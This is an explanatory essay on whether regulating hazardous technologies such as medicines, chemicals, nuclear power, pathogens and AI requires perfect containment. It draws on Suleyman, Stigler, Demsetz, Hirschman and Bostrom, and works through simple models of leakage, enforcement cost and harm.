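# Whether regulating a hazardous technology requires perfect containment of it

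## Containment, leaks and the argument that control must be perfect

Governments regulate many useful but dangerous technologies, among them opioid painkillers, industrial solvents, nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops. They use licences, bans, exposure limits and inspections, but some leakage always occurs. Drugs go missing from pharmacies, factories make banned chemicals in secret, and pollen from modified crops drifts into neighbouring fields. Regulators usually accept some leakage and try to limit the harm. Some people conclude instead that regulating a dangerous technology is pointless because it will get out anyway, and others that only complete control is worth having.

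Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the disagreement urgent. AI systems are software that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost, and some of their developers think the systems could cause a catastrophe. If a rule that fails to contain every copy is no better than no rule, governments can do little about AI except stop it altogether.

### Terms

A *hazardous technology* is a substance, organism, device or technique that can do serious harm when people misuse it or lose control of it. Drain cleaner is a household example. *Perfect containment* means that none of the technology reaches people or places where the rules forbid it. Parents can achieve this at home by never bringing drain cleaner into the house. *Partial containment* reduces forbidden access, delays it or makes it harder, but doesn't end it, as when parents keep the bottle on a high shelf. A *leak* is any hazardous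 material, organism or capability that gets past a control, by accident or on purpose. If a toddler drags a chair to the shelf and reaches the bottle, that is a leak.

*Diversion* is a leak from a legal supply chain into illegal use. A teenager who sells a parent's leftover prescription painkillers at school is diverting them. *Displacement* is a shift of an activity to another place, supplier, method or substance in response to a control. If the shop nearest a school starts checking ages before it sells cigarettes, pupils may walk to the next shop. The first shop no longer sells to them, but they may smoke as much as before.

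US regulators openly allow for some failures of containment in medicine bottles. eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (1973) requires child-resistant packaging to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and its definition expressly allows for packaging that some of them can open. In the test, children aged 42 to 51 months try to open the package. At least 85 percent must fail unaided, and at least 80 percent must still fail after an adult has shown them how. On the largest panel, 200 children, a package passes even if 40 of them open it. At least 90 percent of a panel of older adults must also be able to use the package. This requirement explains much of the tolerance in the child test, since a cap that defeated every child would probably defeat many of the people who need the medicine.

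Child-resistant caps seem to work. According to *Chasing red herrings*, a 2018 paper on medicine vials, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission credit the packaging law with saving more than 900 children's lives since the early 1970s, though they are judging their own agency's rule. In *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, Dervišević, Ajanović and colleagues (2026) also link the packaging to a fall of nearly 45 percent in deaths. They report that more than half of poisonings involve packs that meet the standard, but this does not necessarily mean the caps are ineffective. Where most medicines come in compliant packs, most poisonings will involve those packs, however good the caps are.

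### Three meanings of "containment"

In engineering, containment is a physical barrier, such as the thick shell around a nuclear reactor, which is meant to hold radioactive material in if the reactor fails. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes that people now encounter the word mostly in connection with nuclear power, though it once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion.

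Containment can also mean limiting who has access. Governments monitor enrichment plants, restrict the spread of weapons knowledge and license the people who handle uranium. The material stays in use, so this control depends on the conduct of everyone licensed to handle it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, gives containment its broadest meaning. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines it as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". An extract from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), extends that power to any stage of development or deployment, including the power to keep a technology from spreading in the first place.

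This is an ability, whereas perfect containment is a state of affairs, and either can exist without the other. A government might be able to shut down an industry but choose to let it run. A dangerous technique might stay inside one laboratory for years through luck, even though nobody could stop it once it left. So whether "containment is impossible" is true can depend on which sense the speaker means.

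### Suleyman's claim and his critics

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but Suleyman and Bhaskar end it by insisting that, for everyone's sake, containment must be possible. They are pessimistic because, on their account, almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) to be even harder to contain. Both have very many uses, improve quickly, let a small group do damage on a large scale, and are in some respects increasingly autonomous. States want them for strategic advantage, companies want them for profit, and researchers publish their results openly. Suleyman and Bhaskar still insist on containment because unchecked spread could end in catastrophe, and the attempt to prevent it could end in universal surveillance.

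Suleyman answered "Yes, exactly" when an interviewer for Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) asked whether he was arguing for containment while making the case that it is to some extent impossible.

Much of the paradox comes from a shift in what "containment" means. The book calls for "watertight answers". Yet Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, another extract, limits the idea of a sealed "magic box" to extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens, and otherwise describes containment as a set of guardrails. He thinks regulation will almost certainly leave gaps, but denies that this is an argument against regulating. He also says a technology is easier to contain if it has a single purpose, a physical form, a high price, scarce inputs or a safe substitute. (Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers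 had alternatives.) These are all matters of degree. Watertight containment of AI may well be impossible while guardrails are feasible, and the chapter titles sound dramatic because they use the same word for both.

Critics have mostly attacked Suleyman's proposals. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". They object to his idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety because landing on the moon was a far more tractable problem, closer to engineering than to ending poverty. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect uncontained AI projects and keep them from endangering the world. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Air University, complains that Suleyman weakens his call to action by dwelling on how often containment has failed. Khooshabeh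 and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review with the same title as the book, accept the problem as Suleyman states it but think that nation-states cannot solve it without giving up some sovereignty.

Mitcham and Fuchs's doubt about detection is the most serious of these objections, and how much it matters depends on how severe the danger is. If a single missed project could be catastrophic, a regulator that caught nine in ten would not be enough. For lesser dangers, the same regulator might be well worth funding.

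### The argument from leaks

The thought that a technology "will get out anyway" is usually a remark in passing. Spelled out, it is an argument with three premises:

1. Some of the technology will leak, whatever the rules.
2. A rule that permits leaks has failed.
3. A rule that is bound to fail is not worth its cost.

Therefore, governments should not regulate the technology.

The argument is valid if "fail" means the same thing throughout. Premises 1 and 2 imply that every possible rule fails, so premise 3 counts against all of them. But in premise 2, "fail" means falling short of complete success, while premise 3 is plausible only if it means achieving too little to matter. The medicine cap that 40 out of 200 children can open has failed in the first sense but not in the second, because it still keeps 160 children from the pills.

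A rule can pass a cost-benefit test without containing a technology perfectly. Let *H*₀ be the harm without the rule, *H*₁ the harm with it, and *C* the rule's total cost, including lost benefits of the technology. The rule is worth having when *H*₀ − *H*₁ > *C*, which can hold even if *H*₁ is above zero. A rule that prevents every leak still fails the test if its cost exceeds the harm it prevents.

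If premise 3 is replaced with the claim that the technology is too dangerous for its control to fail, premise 2 leads to a quite different conclusion, that only control without any leaks is acceptable. Someone who reasons this way has to make premise 1 false by force, by watching every laboratory or by forbidding the technology everywhere.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that if the leading developers all held back, others would soon reach the same dangerous capability. In his view, restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay about AI that improves itself continuously, similarly calls for containing such systems "constantly, in perpetuity", with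 every laboratory, start-up and government taking part.

People who want no regulation and people who want total control can both rely on premise 2, so evidence against it weakens both positions. Such evidence weakens total control less, because advocates of total control can still claim that premise 2 is true of a few technologies whose first leak would do most of the damage.

### Slowing a technology without stopping it

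Katja Grace, who does not share Yudkowsky's all-or-nothing view of delay, thinks that people who worry about AI have fallen into a habit of treating any pressure as unlimited and any partial obstacle as no obstacle at all. In her view, they dismiss a regulation if it would not block every dangerous project. She objects that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities", but concedes that her diagnosis may be unfair.

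Grace counters with a list of valuable technologies that societies have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work, then set guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Genetic modification of humans has remained rare in many countries that never formally agreed to avoid it. That restraint has not been perfect. A scientist in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it.

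Grace compiled the list quickly and labels its economic judgements as guesses. It does not tell us how much faster each technology would have moved without the restraint. A later summary of case studies, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, goes into more detail. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the organisation, examined three:

- **Geoengineering**, here the deliberate cooling of the climate, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Those who stand to gain most have not pursued it, and climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented the research.
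- **Nuclear power** has spread to many countries since the 1950s, but Italy banned it outright, and safety oversight in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial for covid took place only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route.

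Nuclear power is the most useful of these cases for judging the argument from leaks, because the restraint was so patchy. France built reactors while Italy refused them. Even so, the restraint prevented more plants than particular rules blocked directly. Builders normally learn to make a new technology more cheaply as they make more of it. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, which slowed that learning and kept costs high, and the high costs discouraged further building.

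AI Impacts acknowledges weaknesses in these cases. The largest is that nobody knows who could have captured the gains. Society would have profited from earlier vaccines, but perhaps no single company would have profited much, in which case the temptation was smaller than the sums suggest. The cases also don't show that slowing a technology was wise. The summary calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and Grace's list includes a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that leaky restraint achieves nothing, but they don't settle whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

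The nuclear case is also limited as a guide to AI. Two power plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so cutting the number of plants reduces the hazard roughly in proportion. AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, matching the success of nuclear regulation would not be enough.

Delay may still be useful in that worse case, depending on what people do with the time. Grace points out that a year's delay gives safety researchers another year to work and allows time for public opinion and relations between governments to change. Suleyman's ten steps towards containment, as Mitcham and Fuchs report them, also include slowing AI temporarily and in some areas to gain time.

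Premise 2 depends on what counts as regulatory failure and on whether harm grows with each leak or arrives with the first. Toxic chemicals also test this premise, since their legal limits are often above zero. Premise 1 is easiest to check against genetically modified crops, where rule-makers expected escape from the start, and against the present controls on AI. Controlled drugs are the hardest test of premise 3, because diversion and illegal manufacture can cancel much of a rule's benefit. Known violations of the bans on ozone-depleting substances and chemical weapons also test premise 3. The proposals to restrict access to AI, build resilience to it or prohibit its development disagree about both premises 2 and 3, and any standard for imperfect control of advanced AI must include a limit on acceptable leakage.

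## What counts as regulatory failure

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument from leaks both depend on what failure means. *Regulatory failure (2)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2022), part of Jeroen van der Heijden's survey of the academic literature, finds no agreed definition and notes that what some people call a major failure may not look like one to others. A later instalment, *Regulatory failure (6)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2022), suggests that people's views on regulation influence which events they see as failures and how they interpret them.

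According to *What Is Government Failure?*, an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation, many people believe that government inaction cannot be a failure. This belief can make imperfect regulation look worse than no regulation. If a regulated chemical poisons ten people, critics can blame the regulator, but if an unregulated one poisons fifty, there may be no regulator to blame.

### Four tests

People who say that a rule has failed usually have one of four tests in mind:

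1. *The leak test.* A rule fails if any of the hazardous thing gets past it.
2. *The goal test.* A rule fails if it misses the goal that its makers set.
3. *The counterfactual test.* A rule fails if harm is no lower than it would have been without the rule. (The *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise.)
4. *The net-benefit test.* A rule fails if its benefits are smaller than its costs.

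Suppose a town sets a low speed limit outside a school, hoping to halve injuries. Some drivers still speed, so the limit fails the leak test. Injuries fall by only a third, so it also fails the goal test. But injuries would have stayed level without the limit, so it passes the counterfactual test. It also passes the net-benefit test if the injuries prevented are worth more than the signs, cameras and drivers' lost time.

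Almost every rule lets some harm through, so checking whether any harm got through can't separate good rules from bad ones. People may still judge rules this way after a disaster. *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, an article in The Regulatory Review, reports Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese's view that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first when something terrible happens. Another Regulatory Review article on the same book notes that regulation is almost never claimed to eliminate risk, so a disaster alone does not prove a fundamental failure.

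The result of the goal test depends on how ambitious the goal is. A government that promises a drug-free society will miss its target even if it saves thousands of lives, while a regulator that promises very little can hardly fail. If the goal is zero, as it also was in a US law on cancer-causing food additives, the goal test is the same as the leak test.

The counterfactual test is better, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the rule, and comparing harm before and after it can mislead. Poisonings might rise after a good packaging law because more households keep medicines, or fall after a useless one because hospitals have improved. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Failure* defines a commission as having failed only when its rules are shown to be the cause of an industry's weak performance.

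The net-benefit test is the hardest to apply because it requires a common unit for deaths, money and inconvenience. It also ignores who bears the burdens, so a rule could pass if it gave millions of people small benefits but ruined a few hundred. Even so, it is the test closest to premise 3, which is about whether a rule's benefits justify its burdens.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an unregulated chemical does 1,000 units of harm a year. A government restricts its sale, but enough still reaches forbidden users to do 600 units of harm. Some buyers switch to another dangerous chemical, which adds 100 units. Firms spend the equivalent of 150 units on complying, and the rule has no other costs. Total harm falls by 300 units, from 1,000 to 700, so the net gain after compliance costs is 150 units.

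Now suppose the substitute is more dangerous and displacement adds 300 units. The original chemical leaks as much as before, but total harm is 900. The rule prevents only 100 units of harm and still costs 150, which is a net loss of 50.

| | Displacement adds 100 | Displacement adds 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm from leaks | 600 | 600 |
| Total harm with the rule | 700 | 900 |
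| Compliance cost | 150 | 150 |
| Net result | gain of 150 | loss of 50 |
| Leak test | fails | fails |
| Goal test, if the goal is to cut harm by a quarter | passes | fails |
| Counterfactual test | passes | passes |
| Net-benefit test | passes | fails |

The leak rate is the same in both columns, but the rule is worth having in only one, so premise 3 does not follow merely because a rule leaks. If displacement is below 250 units, this rule is worth its cost. Between 250 and 400, it still reduces harm, but not by enough to justify the cost. At 400 it has no net effect on harm, and above 400 it increases harm.

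### Comparing a rule with real alternatives

A rule may be better than no rule and still be worse than some other rule. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz distinguished two ways of judging an institution. In the "nirvana approach", people compare it with an ideal and call it inefficient if it falls short. In the "comparative institution approach", they compare it with other arrangements that could actually exist, all of which have flaws. Demsetz allowed that people using the second approach may still measure realistic options against an ideal and pick the one likely to fall short by least (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). Someone can likewise compare policies by how close each comes to perfect containment, without requiring any of them to achieve it.

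Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention and that government, or another body not run for profit, should therefore finance research. Demsetz replied that examining only the market can't show whether government would do better, and he called Arrow's mistake the "grass is always greener" fallacy. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a figure-skating judge who watches the first skater and then gives the prize to the second without watching.

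He identified two more fallacies. One is the fallacy of the free lunch, in which people assume that anything incomplete could be improved. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to extract, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. The other is the "people could be different" fallacy, in which people judge an arrangement by how it would work if human nature changed. For example, they might judge a drug law by how it would work if nobody wanted drugs.

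Someone who rejects a rule because it doesn't prevent all forbidden use is taking the nirvana approach, which compares a real policy with an unattainable ideal. The realistic alternatives to an imperfect licensing scheme might be no rule, a tax, a stricter licence or a total ban, and the use that the scheme forbids would continue to some extent under all of them. A person who wants to replace the licence with a ban therefore needs to estimate how much forbidden use would continue under the ban.

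Demsetz was defending markets against economists who were too quick to recommend government action, and the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, presents him that way. His argument applies equally to regulators, who cannot assume that a rule will remove a serious hazard they have found. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights "exemplifies perfectly" the approach he condemned two years later.

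### Why complete enforcement is rarely worth its cost

Even the best available rule will usually be broken sometimes, because preventing the last few violations tends to be expensive. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), the economist George Stigler says that a society must forgo complete enforcement for one decisive reason: "enforcement is costly." With enough police, a city could identify almost every speeding car, but few cities would want to pay for that many. Stigler was building on Becker (1968), who had asked "how many offenses should be permitted".

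Stigler argued that an enforcement agency should minimise the sum of what it spends on enforcement and the damage from the violations that still occur. In the usual case, where each extra dollar prevents less damage than the one before, the agency should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of damage.

Suppose each inspector costs 50 units. The first would prevent 200 units of harm, the second 90 and the third 30. The agency should hire two. A third inspector would catch some of the remaining leaks, but those leaks do less harm than the inspector would cost.

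Harsher punishment is a limited substitute for catching more offenders, because severe penalties for small offences leave people with no reason to avoid larger ones. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, Stigler says, he may as well take $5,000. Raising a fine does increase the expected penalty, which is $100 for a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, and it costs the state almost nothing. An agency could also catch most of the guilty if it were free to charge large numbers of innocent people, but this would be unjust and would weaken deterrence, since people who may be punished anyway have less reason to obey the law.

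Stigler applies his standard to the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967. The agency may have spent half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeiting. Spending more than the reported loss could still be worthwhile, because $1.66 million is the loss that remained after enforcement, and far more counterfeit money might have circulated without the agency. Stigler judges the spending by whether another dollar would reduce the counterfeit money passed by a dollar.

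Stigler also wants to count the costs a rule imposes on the people it regulates, which agencies tend to overlook. The Federal Trade Commission spent $1,272,000, plus overheads, to inspect 12,625 plants and settle 213 cases about the labelling of furs and textiles. He complains that the agency had no way to tell whether that was too much or too little.

This reasoning still allows very strict control. Stigler expects societies to approach complete enforcement only for "crimes of enormous importance", and a hazard whose first leak could be catastrophic may justify similar spending. It can be worth spending a great deal to stop even the last leak if that leak would do more damage than preventing it would cost. Demsetz therefore goes too far in another paper from 1969, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), when he says that a complete absence of imperfections is efficient only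 if achieving it costs nothing.

### Futility and perversity

Some critics say that a rule will leave the underlying situation as it was, or that it will move society in the opposite direction from the one intended. The economist Albert Hirschman calls these the futility thesis and the perversity thesis in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture that became part of his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He adds a jeopardy thesis, that a reform endangers some earlier achievement. The same rule can hardly have no effect and a strong opposite effect, so different critics usually make the first two arguments.

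In the chemical example, the rule is futile if displacement reaches 400 units and perverse if it goes higher. A critic who shows only that some buyers will switch to a substitute has not shown that the rule is futile or perverse.

Hirschman accepts that perverse effects happen, but doubts that they are nearly as common as people claim. Some side effects are welcome. Some policies give people little opportunity to respond badly. Hardly anyone, for example, would blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit, so "some positive margin survives". Drivers who wear seatbelts may take more risks, but he thinks it unlikely that total deaths would rise. Policymakers also adjust their rules as they learn, so they have a chance to correct perverse effects. This last reason is weaker when a government rarely revises a rule or the harm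 is irreversible.

Hirschman had investigated one such claim himself. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform in Colombia said that it had backfired because landowners evicted the tenants who were supposed to become owners. After examining the historical record, he concluded that the reform had accomplished several useful things.

In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Cass Sunstein (2022) recommends testing futility arguments empirically. He notes that people often call a measure futile when they mean that its effect is small relative to the problem. Smoking kills about 480,000 people a year in the United States. A measure that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would reduce the total by only about 0.2 percent, but at his assumed value of $10 million per life, it would be worth $10 billion a year.

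A sound argument from futility or perversity includes an account of who will change their behaviour and why, and some reason to think the change will be large enough to cancel the benefit. Sunstein describes one that meets much of this standard, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes's argument that automatically enrolling workers in pension plans has often reduced total savings. More workers join, but many stay at a default contribution of 3 percent when they would have chosen a higher rate. Researchers can check that claim against savings data. Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules was also empirical, and its conclusion was milder than its reputation suggests. Sunstein notes that Peltzman found the rules futile, not perverse.

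An argument shouldn't be dismissed just because it fits one of Hirschman's types. Driver, in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, finds all three types in mainstream critics' case against the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a law now almost beyond criticism. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone makes such an argument again, but it doesn't show that the new argument is wrong. Chater and Loewenstein (2022) write in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, a reply to Sunstein, that saying a solution backfires "is not reactionary when it is true".

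### When partial control really does fail

Some leaky rules fail the net-benefit test or even the counterfactual test, and their critics have better arguments than the mere existence of leaks.

One kind of regulatory failure is a rule that binds law-abiding people and misses the dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 people buy a solvent and ten of them plan to poison someone with it. A licensing rule deters 300 ordinary buyers, but the ten get the solvent from a thief. Sales fall by 30 percent while poisonings stay the same. The rule looks effective if officials count sales, but it has only inconvenienced harmless people. Stigler suggests this can happen because agencies like to pursue many easy cases to improve their records, and the easiest offenders to catch are not necessarily the ones who do the most harm. He would have agencies concentrate on frequent violators and on those who do the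 most damage.

This objection is weaker where dangerous people depend on lawful suppliers. If the ten poisoners have to buy from ordinary shops, a licence may stop several of them. The objection is also weaker where most of the harm comes from carelessness. Child-resistant caps bind law-abiding manufacturers and protect the children of law-abiding parents, and those children are the ones at risk. But if the dangerous users have an independent supply and cause nearly all the harm, the objection is correct, and making the rule stricter for everyone else won't help.

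Partial control can also create false security. A parent who thinks a medicine cap is childproof may leave the bottle within reach of a child who can open it. Governments can reduce this danger by being honest about what a rule achieves, such as by calling caps "child-resistant" rather than "childproof". As in Hirschman's seatbelt argument, extra carelessness usually offsets only part of the protection. But it may offset all of it, as in Peltzman's result, so an evaluation should count the harm that people do because they feel safer.

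Chater and Loewenstein think that weak measures, such as labels that encourage healthier eating, can make voters and policymakers complacent and reduce support for stronger ones, such as taxes and regulation. If so, a modest rule could pass the counterfactual test when compared with doing nothing and still leave people worse off than the rule they would otherwise have got. Sunstein considers the evidence very thin, since it comes largely from surveys and doesn't show that any country rejected a strong policy because a weak one was available. He thinks weak measures might just as easily lead to strong ones. Chater and Loewenstein reply that Sunstein relies on surveys in his own work. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't show how often weak measures displace strong ones.

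The objection that rules enrich criminals has a clear economic basis. Hirschman describes the standard argument that a maximum price for bread may push some of it onto the black market, where it costs more, so the average price could rise. Bans can have a similar effect. Suppose a town bans fireworks, and yearly sales fall from 1,000 boxes to 800 while the price doubles from $10 to $20. Fewer fireworks go off, but illegal sellers take in $16,000, whereas shops took in $10,000 before the ban.

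Most of the extra revenue is money that buyers would otherwise have kept, so it doesn't measure harm. The harm comes from what criminals do to earn and protect it, such as bribing officials or attacking rivals. Governments can make illegal selling less profitable by leaving a legal supply in place for approved uses. They can also deter sellers by raising the chance of arrest, since Stigler expects professional criminals to weigh risks and rewards much as people do when choosing an occupation. Even with these measures, a ban has failed if the violence and corruption do more harm than it prevents, even though people use less of the banned product.

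Finally, a rule may be only symbolic. Stigler observes that the public sometimes does not want a law enforced, so legislators keep it in force but cut the agency's budget, and juries acquit. He sees some merit in this, because a budget is easier to adjust every year than a statute is to rewrite, and because limited enforcement lets an agency concentrate on chronic drunkenness and leave ordinary drinking alone. Symbolic laws can also work without much enforcement if people obey them out of respect for the law or fear of their neighbours' disapproval, but researchers should then be able to find a change in behaviour. If they look carefully and find none, the rule has failed the counterfactual test, and it may also have given legislators an excuse not to pass a better one.

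## When one leak is enough and when it is not

Stigler's agency can work out how many inspectors to hire only if it knows how much harm each one would prevent. The harm prevented depends on the *harm function* *H*(*L*), which gives the harm that results when an amount *L* of the hazard leaks. The shape of *H* determines whether stopping half the leakage removes half the harm, all of it or hardly any.

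### Harm in proportion to the leak

In the simplest case, each leaked unit does about the same damage, so *H*(*L*) = *kL*, where *k* is the harm per unit. If each stolen can of solvent poisons two people on average, a control that halves thefts from 100 cans to 50 also halves poisonings, from 200 to 100, even though 50 cans are still stolen.

The harm from pollution often depends roughly on the total amount released. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that where a country cuts greenhouse gases doesn't matter, because only the total counts. He adds that the first unit of pollution often costs almost nothing to remove and later units cost more. When harm depends on the total and removal gets more expensive, the best policy will usually leave some leakage.

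### Harm above a threshold

Some hazards do no harm until the leak passes a threshold. Suppose a river can dilute 100 kilograms of a toxin a day without hurting the fish, and factories spill 300. A rule that cuts the spill to 150 kilograms would save no fish, even though it halves the leak. A rule that cuts it to 90 would save them all, even though 90 kilograms would still go into the river every day. Partial control can therefore prevent all of the harm or none of it, and a regulator who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which to expect.

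In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a technology that would let an average person kill at least a million people. He guesses that partial control, such as persuading half the people willing to use it to change their minds, would reduce the risk to civilization by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from very small to very large.

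Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed for disaster lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Without controls, disaster is certain. Cutting the attackers to 5,000 lowers its probability only to about 92 percent, and cutting them to 100 lowers it to 50 percent. When the threshold is this uncertain, a control has to be very strong to make much difference.

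### Harm from a single release

With a few hazards, the first leak does nearly all the damage. The standard example is a pathogen that starts a deadly pandemic. *H* jumps from zero to an enormous loss *D* as soon as anything gets out, so the important questions are whether and when a release happens.

If the chance of a catastrophic leak is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *T* years is

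1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Imperfect control can be useful even where one leak is enough to cause a catastrophe. A control that cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces the 50-year risk from about 64 percent to about 40 percent and doubles the average wait from 50 years to 100. It may also be worth a lot of money. If the catastrophe would cost a million units, cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point is worth 10,000 units a year.

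But a constant annual risk accumulates. At 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk still reaches 63 or 64 percent, though it takes about 100 years instead of the 50 it would take at 2 percent. Yudkowsky's complaint that restraint merely postpones the deadline is correct if the risk stays constant and nobody uses the extra time.

There are two ways to respond. One is to keep lowering the yearly chance of a leak. If it starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, the total risk of a leak is about 32 percent after 50 years and never rises much above 33 percent. The other is to use the delay to develop something that makes a leak survivable, such as a vaccine. Bostrom uses the term *differential technological development* for the general policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after.

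The same formula applies to people and places as well as years. If 100 laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a pathogen this year, the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. With ten such laboratories, it is under 10 percent. This is a good argument for keeping the most dangerous materials at few sites. It is also one reason to favor Bostrom's suggestion that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

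Bostrom notes that the problem arises even among well-meaning people. If 100 scientists each decide independently whether to publish a weapon design, and 99 judge it unwise, the hundredth can still publish. He calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. A rule that relies on everyone's good judgement becomes less reliable as more people are able to act.

### Harm from something that reproduces

Diseases and invasive organisms make more of themselves, so a small leak can turn into a large one. (Modified genes can also spread from plant to plant.) Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number *R*₀, the average number of new cases that each case causes when nothing stops it. If a control blocks a share *c* of transmissions, the number becomes

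*R* = *R*₀(1 − *c*).

The outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With *R*₀ = 3, blocking 50 percent of transmissions leaves *R* at 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing. Blocking 70 percent brings *R* down to 0.9, and the outbreak ends although 30 percent of transmissions still get through. Ending the outbreak requires blocking more than 1 − 1/*R*₀ of transmissions, which here is two-thirds.

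Leaks are tolerable when controls block enough transmission to keep *R*, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. At *R* = 0.9, each imported case leads to about ten cases in all, counting itself, and then the chain stops. Weaker controls that leave *R* above 1 can still slow the spread. One case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of transmission if *R* is 3, but only about 58 if *R* is 1.5, which is few enough for health officials to trace.

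The critical share of transfers that must be blocked rises quickly for things that spread easily. If everyone who receives a computer file passes it on to 100 others, a censor has to block more than 99 percent of the transfers before the file stops spreading. For a hazard like that, preventing the first release makes far more sense than trying to block later copies.

Reproduction also changes whether preventing the last few cases is worth the cost. Stigler's usual advice is to stop enforcing a rule when preventing the next violation would cost more than the harm it would do. Barrett (2004) shows in *Eradication versus control* why this can be wrong for a disease. If slightly more vaccination would wipe out a tightly controlled disease, the extra effort prevents only a few infections now, but it also ends the need to vaccinate. Barrett concludes that where eradication is feasible, a society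 should either eradicate the disease or control it fairly loosely, and that keeping it just above zero forever is never the best choice.

His main example is smallpox, which still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. The international effort to eradicate it cost about $100 million over roughly ten years, beyond the cost of ordinary control, and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

The last cases of a disease can be very hard to reach. *Guinea Worm Eradication*, a 2026 review of the campaign against the parasite, reports only 10 human cases worldwide in 2025, but 147 infected animals in Chad alone, from which the disease could return. *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics*, a 2025 modelling paper, notes that the end of an eradication campaign tends to be harder than managers expect, because they have to find the final pockets of infection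 among large numbers of susceptible hosts.

### Weakest links and best shots

In most cases many people or countries each supply part of the control, and the result depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Let *x*ᵢ be the effort of person *i* and *X* the protection that everybody gets:

- **Summation:** *X* is the sum of all the *x*ᵢ, as when households cut their water use during a drought.
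- **Weakest link:** *X* is the smallest *x*ᵢ. On a low island where each resident maintains a stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** *X* is the largest *x*ᵢ. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough.

People tend to contribute too little to anything that benefits everyone, since they can enjoy it without contributing. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. An islander who neglects her wall floods her own house along with everyone else's, so she can't rely on her neighbours' work. A laboratory that stops looking for a vaccine, by contrast, can still hope that another will find one. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

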